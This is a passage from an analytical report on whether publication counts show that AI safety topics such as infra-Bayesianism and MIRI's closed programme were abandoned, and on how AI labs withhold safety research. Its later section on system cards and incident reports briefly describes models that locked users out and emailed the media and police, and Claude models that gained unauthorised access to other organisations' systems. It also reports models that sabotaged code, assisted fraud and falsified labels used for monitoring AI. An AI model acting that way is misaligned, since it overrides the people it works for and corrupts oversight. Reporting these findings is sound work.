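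This error rate determines how strongly the 8 papers count against abandonment. If abandonment would still leave an average of 3 papers a year, from latecomers and misclassified papers together, the probability of counting 8 or more would be 1.2%, compared with 26% if the average were still 6. That likelihood ratio, about 20 to 1 in favor of continued work, is fairly strong evidence that people were still working on the topic. If errors alone produced 6 papers a year, the count would provide no evidence. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data once a venue accepts their paper, and anyone could then settle the matter by reading 37 abstracts.

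### Lost standing

The claim that agent foundations declined is still partly right. Safety papers at these conferences increased 38-fold, by 1,248 a year, and agent foundations accounted for 2 of the additional papers. Many people must have entered the field during these years, and probably very few of them chose this topic, or at least few who did were publishing at these conferences. As the field grew from tiny to large, the topic went from a sizeable part of it to a marginal one. This probably affects who reviews its papers, how easily a student can find a supervisor, and whether funders regard it as central.

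The share may have fallen because newcomers judged agent foundations unpromising or too remote from current systems. Another possible reason is that research on language models can absorb many more people quickly, because each new model gives them something to test, whereas a mathematical problem doesn't become easier to divide up when more people arrive. The conference figures are consistent with both explanations.

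Loss of standing can lead to abandonment if the existing researchers leave and nobody replaces them, so recruitment is worth checking separately. The paper count alone doesn't show whether new people are joining. The 8 papers in 2025 could come from the same few people who wrote the 6 in 2020, or from an entirely new group. In the second case, the original researchers would all have abandoned agent foundations even though the number of papers rose.

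## Infra-Bayesianism: a small group and the delay between forum posts and papers

Infra-Bayesianism is a branch of agent foundations with few enough researchers to follow by name. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as "Diffractor", introduced it in a series of forum posts in August 2020. Their first arXiv paper on it came almost four years later, so for most of that time anyone judging the topic by arXiv would have thought nobody was working on it.

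### What infra-Bayesianism studies

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability for everything the learner might observe. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predict what it observes. The usual guarantees for this method assume that the true environment is on the list, an assumption called realizability. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would be far too complex for the agent to handle. Other agents make the problem worse, since if Alice and Bob are each trying to learn the other's strategy, Alice's list would have to contain Bob's way of learning about Alice.

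Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to leave some things open. The hypothesis contains a set of probability distributions (a credal set), and the learner doesn't assign odds to the members of the set. It chooses the action whose expected reward is highest in the worst case:

best action = the *a* that maximises min over *P* in the set of E_P[reward of *a*]

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with two urns of 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture. Most people would pay less for a $100 bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red can explain this, because the two bets would then have to be worth $100 in total. Suppose instead that the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, a bet on either colour has a 0.4 probability of winning, so each bet is worth $40.

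The same idea applies to learning. In another of Kosoy's examples, a program sets a city's traffic lights each day, and residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. A hypothesis fixes the average total number of trips but allows any split between the two, including one that depends on the lights. The program can learn the total from experience without a model of what makes people prefer the beach.

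Researchers measure such a learner by its regret:

regret after *T* rounds = *T* × *V* − expected total reward

Here *V* is the highest reward per round that someone who knew the correct hypothesis could guarantee. Kosoy proved that regret in a broad class of these problems grows roughly with the square root of *T*. Regret is therefore about ten times as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100, and the average loss per round is about a tenth as large.

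The full theory uses more general objects than sets of distributions, partly so that the learner's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

### From the first posts to the papers of 2026

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), an arXiv paper and a forerunner of infra-Bayesianism, studied predictions from hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa worked together for about five months before posting *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which opened the series that gave the subject its name. They later added a note to the post saying that the series contains some results not covered anywhere else.

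When the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Kosoy in March 2021, she was a research associate at MIRI and worked on alignment full-time. A year later, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described several unpublished results, which she called preliminary. One was an infra-Bayesian account of quantum mechanics that she had only sketched. A forum post on that subject, by another author, appeared in February 2024, so even forum posts can come nearly two years after the research they cover.

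Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is dated 10 May 2024. Appel and Kosoy's paper followed in April 2025 and improved one of the thesis's bounds. In May 2026 a new group (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues) published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small decision problems, and found that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

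The latest paper, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026), studies how much computation an infra-Bayesian agent needs, which Kosoy had called very much an open question in the 2022 interview. It gives an algorithm for a special case that runs in polynomial time and keeps the square-root regret. It also shows that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

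The next table compares the papers with the posts that LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists under that tag.

| Year | Infra-Bayesian papers on arXiv | Tagged forum posts | Researchers with new work include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 9 | Kosoy, Appel |
| 2021 | 0 | 9 | Kosoy, Appel |
| 2022 | 0 | 12 | Kosoy, Appel |
| 2023 | 0 | 18 | Kosoy, Appel |
| 2024 | 1 | 5 | Kosoy |
| 2025 | 1 | 16 | Kosoy, Appel, Brittany Gelb |
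| 2026 (to early October) | 2 | 0 by late May | Kosoy, Vinayak Pathak, Aryal's group |

The zeros for 2020 to 2023 are probably right, though an obscure paper could have been missed. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), the forum post that announced her thesis, Kosoy calls the thesis the first attempt to prove substantial regret bounds in this setting, apart from a paper by Tian and colleagues. That paper proves such a bound but presents it as a result about games between two opponents, so it belongs in the count only if the classifier goes by the mathematics rather than the authors' description.

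The 2025 figure also depends on whether one counts closely related papers. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which studies hypotheses that allow several correct answers to the same question, would raise the count to 2.

A keyword search would have done worse. Kosoy left "infra-Bayesian" out of her thesis title because her bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class, so in her view the method isn't Bayesian in any meaningful sense. A LessWrong post titled *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025) announced a paper whose official title has "robust" in place of "infra-Bayesian". Of the four papers in the table, only Aryal and colleagues' has "infra-Bayesian" in its title or abstract, so a search for that word would have found nothing before May 2026. The abstracts from 2024 and 2025 don't mention alignment or safety either, so a classifier like Silva and Oduro's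 would probably have missed both papers.

Forum post counts are also an imprecise measure of research activity. Five of the nine posts from 2020 contain only proofs for the others. The 2023 total includes a critical review, a question from a reader and two posts about a $500 prize for explaining the theory. The total fell from 18 in 2023 to 5 in 2024, but posts written by Kosoy or Appel alone fell only from 3 to 2. Most of the drop came from other people writing less about the subject. The first arXiv paper on infra-Bayesianism appeared that same year.

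### Publication delay and how to correct for it

A paper may also appear later in one corpus than in another. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a shorter version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* in 2025, the year after the thesis. *Ambiguous Online Learning* was on arXiv in June 2025 and in the proceedings of COLT, a conference on learning theory, in 2026. A count restricted to journals and conference proceedings would therefore place both works a year later than an arXiv count would. Riedel and Deibel assign preprints to their year of formal publication, which would remove the only 2024 paper from that year's count.

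Delay of this kind makes the latest years look worse than they are. Suppose researchers finish 20 works on a topic every year, and a corpus has recorded 40% of a year's works by the end of that year, 70% by the end of the next, 90% a year later and all of them after four years. At the end of the fourth year, the corpus looks like this:

| Year of the work | Recorded count | Fraction recorded so far | Count ÷ fraction |
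|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| Year 3 | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| Year 4 | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The recorded count falls by 60% even though the researchers produce as much as before. Dividing each count by the fraction recorded so far gives the true figure. To estimate these fractions, an analyst needs the date each record entered the corpus, and can then check how much of the final total for older, complete years had arrived after one, two and three years. An analyst with old copies of the database can more simply compare this year's count today with last year's count as it stood a year ago. In the example, both would be 8.

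The correction fails if the delay changes. Suppose reviewers become slower, and the corpus records only 25% of the latest year's 20 works by the end of that year. The analyst sees 5 works, divides by the old 40% and gets 12.5, a false decline of more than a third. A shorter delay can hide a real decline. If researchers finish only 10 works but start posting preprints immediately, so that 80% appear in the first year, the count is again 8 and the corrected figure is again 20. Using a fraction from a faster field also makes the corrected figure too low. This could happen with an average for all of AI, since mathematical papers may take longer to write and review than experimental ones.

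Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies chance variation, which is already relatively large when counts are small. One missing paper lowers the corrected count by 2.5. A count of 8 becomes 20 after correction, with a 95% interval from 9 to 39, which is compatible with the work having halved or nearly doubled.

The correction would not have helped with infra-Bayesianism between 2020 and 2023, because the count was zero, and zero divided by any fraction is still zero. It can only account for works that will eventually enter the corpus. The 2020 posts were not under review at a journal, and Kosoy's thesis contained new results rather than a formal version of the old ones. Of the six factors in the product, low coverage was the reason most of the early work was missing, and that work would not have appeared on arXiv later.

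Part of the four-year gap is probably due to the time it took to get results that a journal would publish. Kosoy said in 2022 that her article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which applies the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, had not yet proved any bounds on an agent's losses. Inexperience may also contribute. A commenter on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* suggested that some alignment work is never formally published because its authors lack the right guidance.

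### A topic that depends on a few people

For a group this small, a year without papers is weak evidence that it has abandoned the topic. A group that posts one arXiv paper every four years on average will post none in 78% of years, by the Poisson formula. If it has abandoned the topic, the chance of an empty year is close to 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, and it rises to only 2.7 after four empty years in a row.

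A year without papers would now be stronger evidence that the topic had been abandoned. At two papers a year, the chance of an empty year while work continues is about 14%, so the likelihood ratio in favor of abandonment would be about 7. But this calculation assumes the papers are independent, and they are far from independent, since Kosoy wrote or co-wrote three of the four in the table. If she fell ill or took another job, a year could easily pass without a paper, and the arXiv record would not show whether she intended to return.

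A count by organisation could also mislead. She was at MIRI in 2021, but her 2025 papers give the Technion in Haifa as her affiliation, so someone counting only MIRI's publications would have missed her later work on the same question.

The group is also vulnerable to funding shortfalls. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on infra-Bayesianism. According to the page, the request raised nothing.

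The strongest evidence of abandonment would have been Kosoy and Appel both moving to unrelated problems while nobody else took up the work. For part of 2026 there was some reason to suspect that Kosoy was moving on. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) began a series on predicting highly repetitive sequences, and its abstract does not mention sets of distributions. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses hypotheses that allow several answers, but only in an appendix, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) followed in September. Her paper with Pathak a month later showed that she had not left infra-Bayesianism.

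Other people's work matters more for whether the topic could survive without Kosoy. When asked in 2022 what others were doing that fitted well with infra-Bayesianism, she could not name much. Since then, Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) has given newcomers an easier introduction than the 2020 posts, and Gelb wrote nine of the 16 tagged posts from 2025. Aryal and colleagues, a group of 15 people who wrote none of the earlier papers, built their agent partly from the theory in Appel's and Gelb's forum posts. But they worked together through the mentoring programme SPAR, and many may never return to the subject. A second paper from some of them would be better evidence that infra-Bayesianism no longer depends on its founders.

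## MIRI's unpublished research, 2018 to 2020

Work on infra-Bayesianism appeared on a public forum years before the first arXiv paper about it. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that supported some of that work, decided in November 2018 to keep most of its new results internal. Its largest research programme of the next two years therefore produced almost no public output to count, on arXiv or anywhere else.

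The programme had begun in 2017, and Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, described it only in outline. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps until it performs well. The resulting network is hard to interpret. MIRI's researchers hoped to find a different foundation for building AI that would produce systems people could understand and direct. They also wanted to identify parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Soares reported that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon".

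### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under the new policy, most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

MIRI withheld research partly because publishing it might speed up AI capabilities. Soares explained this risk with two comparisons from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a similar discovery about alignment would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could turn out like either one, and that it would be very hard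 to tell which in advance.

He also thought that publishing inhibited his colleagues. Researchers who expected to share their ideas tended to avoid any whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the impressions of people at the institute that adopted the policy.

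The last main reason was the effort of writing. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's work at the time to Faraday's notes and argued that most people would lose little by waiting for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

Soares expected that under the policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, outsiders would give it less useful feedback, and donors would have less to judge it by. He wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it had become workable partly because money was less scarce.

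Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the decision the most extreme response yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios it was useful for somebody to try this, if only to show others the consequences. Among people who followed MIRI's work, some thought the researchers would benefit from fewer distractions, while a doctoral student working on related problems feared spending a dissertation on results that MIRI already had.

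### Staff, money and published work

MIRI was expanding at the time. MIRI (2017) had set a goal of hiring around ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. MIRI (2019) reported that eight had joined and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. That implies a team of about 11 when the hiring began.

The budget grew even faster. MIRI (2018) put its 2017 spending at $2.1 million. The figures for later years come from the 2019 fundraiser and two MIRI annual reports, *2018 in Review* (2019) and *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

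| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | just over $3.75 million | around $6 million | slightly above $7.4 million |
| New research staff | 3 | 5 (arithmetic) | 1 expected, and some departures |
| Examples of public work | An introduction to the problems of agent foundations | A paper on trained models that pursue goals of their own | Infra-Bayesianism, and a new mathematical model of agents |
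| Technical results listed from the 2017 programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIRI's verdict on that programme | Steady and significant progress, but slower than it would like | Steady progress, but slower than expected | Largely failed |

MIRI's research grew less than its spending, which nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019 while the research team grew by about three-quarters. In 2018, MIRI spent around $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office and $170,000 on interns, and ran a series of recruitment workshops. It went over budget in 2020 largely because it relocated staff and took precautions during the pandemic.

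Not every new researcher joined the closed programme. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, published regularly on the Alignment Forum. MIRI did not say how many people worked on each programme, but it called the directions begun in 2017 its largest focus of the past few years. Because the team was also growing, the closed work almost certainly expanded.

It is harder to tell whether MIRI published less overall. Its review of 2018 lists about 30 technical posts and papers, and its review of 2020 lists 19, more than a third fewer, but the two lists were compiled differently. The 2018 review covers the research one area at a time and includes posts by summer interns, whereas for much of the 2020 review MIRI asked a few researchers to choose highlights.

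A better sign of withheld work is that MIRI's published progress in 2018 fell short of what Scott Garrabrant, who led the research on agent foundations, had predicted. He gave each of five areas a predicted score, where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. The published work scored lower than he predicted in three areas and matched his prediction in the other two. MIRI explained that more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of the research's overall progress. Disappointing research would also have lowered the scores, so they can't show how much of the shortfall was due to secrecy.

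Some work stayed unpublished because nobody wrote it up. Soares had solved the original version of the tiling problem, which concerns agents that modify themselves. In 2018 he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't spending much time on papers. In May 2019 MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming, but did not include it among its highlights for 2019 or 2020.

Older work can keep a publication count up after a group becomes secretive. One of MIRI's highlights for 2019 was a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein that a philosophy journal had just accepted. They had presented it at a workshop in 2017, before the policy existed.

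### What a count of zero can show

Secrecy lowers the fraction released, which is one of the six factors multiplied together in the first section. If that fraction is zero, the recorded count is zero, however many researchers there are. Nobody could have told from MIRI's publications whether it had put two people on the closed programme or all 20.

The publication count will be zero whether the researchers keep all their work secret or have stopped working. The likelihood ratio for these two explanations is therefore exactly 1, so the count supports neither the claim that they have stopped nor the organisation's claim that they haven't.

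If a team publishes only some of its results, its publication count still gives a little evidence about whether it has stopped work. Suppose a team produces 20 results a year and releases each one with a probability of 1 in 20, independently of the others. It will publish one result a year on average and none in 36% of years. A team that has stopped will publish nothing in any year, so a year without publications is about 2.8 times as likely if the team has stopped as if it is still working. If the team releases only 1 result in 100, the ratio falls to 1.2.

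An analyst would need to know the release rate to use such a ratio, and a policy like MIRI's makes that rate hard to predict. MIRI itself declined to register new predictions for 2019 because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose.

### How the programme ended

In December 2019, MIRI still planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. Soares was disappointed that clarifying his own ideas had taken so much time, but he felt a little less confused each week and expected more exciting results before long.

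A year later he reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Speed also mattered because he believed alignment researchers had to finish before somebody built AI with general human-level abilities. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also announced that the institute was scaling back the work after making less concrete progress than it had expected.

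These statements date the change to within a year. MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley in March 2020 and credited the new living and working arrangements with faster discussions and more changes of direction. It said the biggest of those changes was the retreat from the 2017 programme, so the decision to retreat probably came between March and December.

Winding down the unpublished research programme could not lower MIRI's publication count, because the programme had no public results while it was growing. MIRI's budget would not have revealed the change either, because MIRI spent more in 2020 than in any of the three previous years and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. A large budget was good evidence that MIRI was still active, but it did not show which research the money paid for.

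The announcement also doesn't quite show that MIRI abandoned the programme. Some staff left and others turned to new experiments, but a third group stayed to try to rescue it, and Soares still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI continued to support the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it changed strategy again and began to prioritise policy and public communication over research, mainly because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time and had found policymakers more receptive than it expected. The programme was no longer the research leaders' main focus by the end of 2020, but MIRI as a whole had not abandoned it by then.

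### Agent foundations continued

The 2020 announcement does not show that MIRI ended its agent foundations research. Soares had said in 2018 that this research remained a major focus alongside the new programme. He saw the two as closely related because both aimed to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment, but the new programme relied more on software and could use engineers as well as mathematicians.

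MIRI considered its most interesting public research of 2020 to be its agent foundations work on infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Cartesian frames are a mathematical model that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Someone who counted only MIRI's public output could have concluded that 2020 was a productive year, although MIRI's largest programme failed that year.

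Public work makes it much easier to follow a change of direction. Around December 2018, Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, turned against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems. He moved from traditional decision theory towards an approach closer to Kosoy's and explained the change in public posts.

The published work on agent foundations shows only the minimum that MIRI did on the topic. The non-disclosure policy also covered most of MIRI's other research, and MIRI warned that its publications were not representative of all its work. If MIRI had posted less about agent foundations, that alone would not have shown whether its researchers were doing less work on the topic or only releasing less of it.

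### How outsiders could have checked

If a lack of papers is no evidence against secret research, any organisation could claim to be doing some. Donors raised this problem soon after MIRI announced its policy. From outside, an institute with important secrets looks much like one that has produced nothing, or one whose staff overestimate their own ideas. This objection is serious, but it only shows that evidence of secret research has to come from sources other than publications.

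MIRI's audited accounts could have confirmed that it was paying a growing staff, but not how much those people did or what they worked on. Its hiring gives some indication. Soares said the new programme needed programmers who could work with Haskell and abstract mathematics, and MIRI then recruited Edward Kmett, who maintained many of Haskell's core software libraries. He moved to Berkeley in 2019 to work more closely with the team. It would be odd to recruit a specialist with other options for a programme that was doing no real work, although MIRI also valued his independent work on programming languages.

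Former employees can also confirm that a project existed, roughly how many people worked on it and when it stopped, without revealing technical details. Several people left MIRI when it changed direction in 2020, and an investigator could have compared their accounts.

Somebody has to read the research to judge it. A donor could appoint a reviewer who examines a sample in confidence and reports only whether it contains real progress. An organisation that won't allow this could still publish a cryptographic hash of each internal report, a short string that anyone with the text can calculate, but that doesn't reveal the text. If the organisation later releases the report, readers can recalculate the hash and verify that the text existed when the hash was published. This would not show that the report was any good, and it would not help if the report was never released.

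In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), one reader suggested that the institute share indirect information about withheld projects, such as each project's type, the hours spent on it and whether it was still active. Regular reports of this kind would have been especially useful in 2020, because readers could have seen from a fall in hours that the programme was shrinking. A MIRI employee replied that the institute publishes some lists of outputs and some budget breakdowns in some years, and that the lack of complete ones was not due to fear of speeding up AI.

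## Safety research that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep internal or publish elsewhere

MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its results, so its publication count was clearly not a reliable measure of its work. The large AI companies are harder to judge because they publish a lot of safety research but also hold some back. The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (8 January 2026) tried to estimate from public output how much of each company's research concerns safety. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. It found that OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Its author was most surprised by a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

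### How the January 2026 count worked

The author wrote a program to collect the title and date of every item. Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, then estimated from the title alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety if its safety probability was above 0.5. For each company, the author fitted a line made of joined straight segments (a piecewise-linear spline) to show how the chance of an item being about safety changed over time.

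Titles can hide a topic. Anthropic's "Putting up Bumpers", for example, is about catching and fixing misalignment in case nobody can prevent it. The method also gives every item equal weight, although a post on a company's front page differs greatly from an entry in an index of papers. The author called this the biggest fault of the analysis and advised readers to discount the comparison between DeepMind and the other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Equal weighting matters less for the trend within one company, provided that the company keeps publishing in the same places.

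A reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on its separate *Alignment Science Blog*, which the program used to collect articles seemed to have missed. The author agreed to add that blog in a second version and released Gemini's classifications.

Anthropic's blog index lists 5 entries for 2022, 6 for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 37 for 2025, so this outlet, which the publication counts leave out, grew fastest in the years when the safety share seemed to be falling. The growth in entries exaggerates the growth in research. Most of the early entries are substantial papers, such as the one that introduced Constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), but the blog also includes research notes that its team doesn't consider worth a full publication, and a few later entries are job announcements or data releases.

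The reader had Claude list examples of articles missing from the main site. Excluding fellowship announcements, the list contains 14 articles, 2 from 2024 and 12 from 2025 according to the blog's index. The next table shows how much these could matter, using invented figures for the main site and the numbers of missing articles from the reader's list.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the main site (invented) | 20 | 20 | 35 |
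| Safety posts among them (invented) | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Safety share | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Missing safety articles on the list | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Safety share with these added | 60% | 55% | 55% |

Most of the fall disappears. About 18 missing articles in 2025 would remove all of it, and the reader wrote that there were many more than the list included. The omission is large enough to explain much of a steep decline, but the example doesn't prove that Anthropic's safety share held steady, because the size of the correction depends on the starting figures.

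### Why a company's safety share is hard to interpret

The number of safety publications on Anthropic's main site depends on which teams one counts as doing safety research. The site's research page gives the number of posts by each team.

| Team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 51 |
| Frontier Red Team | 38 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Engineering | 28 |
| Economics | 26 |
| Societal Impacts | 25 |
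| Science | 18 |

If each post belongs to one team, alignment accounts for 51 of 221 posts, or 23%. Alignment, interpretability and the red team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do, together account for 56%. Without the posts on economics and science, that broader share would be 70%. A company that begins to publish on economics and science can therefore lower its safety share considerably without publishing less on safety.

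Selective secrecy also distorts safety's share of a company's published research. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 other projects every year. If it publishes half of its safety work but only a tenth of the rest, outsiders see 10 safety items and 8 others, so safety appears to make up 56% of its research. If it later publishes half of everything, outsiders see 10 safety items and 40 others, and the share drops to 20%, which is the true figure, even though the company's research has not changed. According to the January count, Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal, which would have a similar effect.

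Safety's share of DeepMind's publications, by contrast, probably understates its share of the company's research, because DeepMind publishes a lot of work on applying AI to the sciences, which gives little away to competitors. Most readers want to know how much of the work on frontier language models concerns safety, but this is hard to tell from publications because these companies publish little of their research on making such models more capable.

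An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), covered only papers relevant to developing AI safely and found 80 from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. Its authors issued a correction in September 2024 because faults in the code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers from the first version. They found few or no papers on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the result. They also didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to do this research. In 2025, four entries on Anthropic's blog described work with such models, so the small number of papers was a poor predictor of what at least one of the companies would do next.

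### Evidence that companies withhold safety research

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, Nolan writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

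DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. It did not deny the story, and seven insiders are good sourcing for a story of this kind, so the rules very probably did become stricter. The story is weaker evidence about alignment, because the embargo applied to generative AI in general. But such rules seem especially likely to affect two kinds of alignment research: methods that make a model follow instructions better, which are also commercially valuable, and tests that catch Gemini deceiving its users, which expose a weakness in a Google product.

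An embargo lowers a lab's publication count temporarily, while refusing permission to publish can lower it for good. Suppose a lab finishes 40 papers a year at an even pace, and on 1 April it begins to hold every new paper for six months. That year it releases the 10 papers from January to March at once and the 10 from April to June by the end of December, so the count falls from 40 to 20. The next year the count returns to 40, because the lab is releasing papers at the old rate, only six months late. If the count stays at 20, the embargo can't be the reason. The lab may be refusing permission to publish some papers, or its researchers may be doing less research.

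At least one researcher has made a similar complaint under his own name. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic partly because he was frustrated by obstacles to publishing his work, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Carlini's account is first-hand, and he risked his standing with a former employer by giving it, but it describes the experience of one person who had unusually many results to publish.

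The evidence from 2026 is thinner. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions safety researchers at DeepMind, known to its author, who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This is directly about safety research, but it is hearsay from an unknown number of people. Nolan reports that Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of technical staff, linked DeepMind's stricter rules to its trouble keeping researchers. The timing is consistent with that link, but current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large pay offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

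About a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic. If some of them continued a safety project there, DeepMind's publication count for that topic would fall and Anthropic's would rise. Someone who looked only at DeepMind's papers could mistake the drop for a loss of interest in the topic.

The most quoted source on OpenAI is Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should publish more of it. Willison (2025) notes that French-Owen had spent just over a year there, which put him in the top 30% by length of service because the staff had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 in that time. He could see a good deal of the company's work, and his essay also defends OpenAI, saying that more people work on safety than outsiders might guess. But he gave no numbers, and by safety he mostly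 meant practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons.

An OpenAI employee who works on catastrophic risks replied that the company publishes most of its research on those risks but doesn't do very much of it. Both men could be right, because OpenAI may publish only a small part of its safety work, broadly defined, but most of the small amount that fits a narrower definition. The employee added that OpenAI rewards people more for putting safeguards into products than for writing papers. But another researcher said that he had met resistance to publishing such work on several OpenAI projects, and the employee accepted that his own experience was probably unusual.

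If the employee is right about the rewards, much safety work stays internal even though nobody decided to keep it secret. Writing a paper takes weeks, and a researcher whose promotion depends on the next product has little reason to take that time. This lowers the publication count just as an embargo would, but it wouldn't appear in any published rule.

Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, said that the company publishes safety research quite freely but leaves some unpublished, partly because publishing takes effort. Both spoke anonymously about their own employer, so their statements deserve less weight than Carlini's. The blog's 37 entries for 2025 are at least consistent with what they said.

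### Findings inside system cards and incident reports

Companies also publish alignment findings in documents that a paper count would miss or treat as a single item. The main one is the system card, which a developer releases with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. Model reports have included safety sections since at least 2022, when Google's PaLM paper had one.

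Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports that the model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed the media and the police in tests where the user was doing something seriously wrong and the model had instructions to take initiative. The result drew wide press coverage, and an academic group would probably have written a separate paper about it. The system card includes it among many other findings, and the card's title names only the models, so a classifier that uses only titles would be unlikely to label it as alignment research.

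In 2026 Anthropic also published alignment findings in incident reports. One report, featured under alignment on its research page, assesses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. "Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026", posted on the *Alignment Science Blog* in July, combines four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Each document would count as a single blog post and would not appear in a count of conference papers.

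Suppose a company runs 12 alignment studies every year. In the first year it publishes a paper on each. In the second it publishes papers on 4 and reports the other 8 in one system card. The number of papers falls by two-thirds, and counting the system card as well raises the total only to 5.

Counting findings instead of documents would correct for this, but someone would have to read the documents and decide what counts as a separate finding. Page counts are a poor substitute because a company repeats many of the same tests on every new model, so a long system card may contain little new research. An analyst would have to separate studies that introduce a method or test a new hypothesis from routine checks, and two analysts could easily classify the same study differently.

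DeepMind's alignment team has a Medium blog, mainly for papers it has already released. OpenAI has opened an alignment blog that resembles Anthropic's, so the January count could develop the same gap for OpenAI as it has for Anthropic.

### When a company closes a safety team

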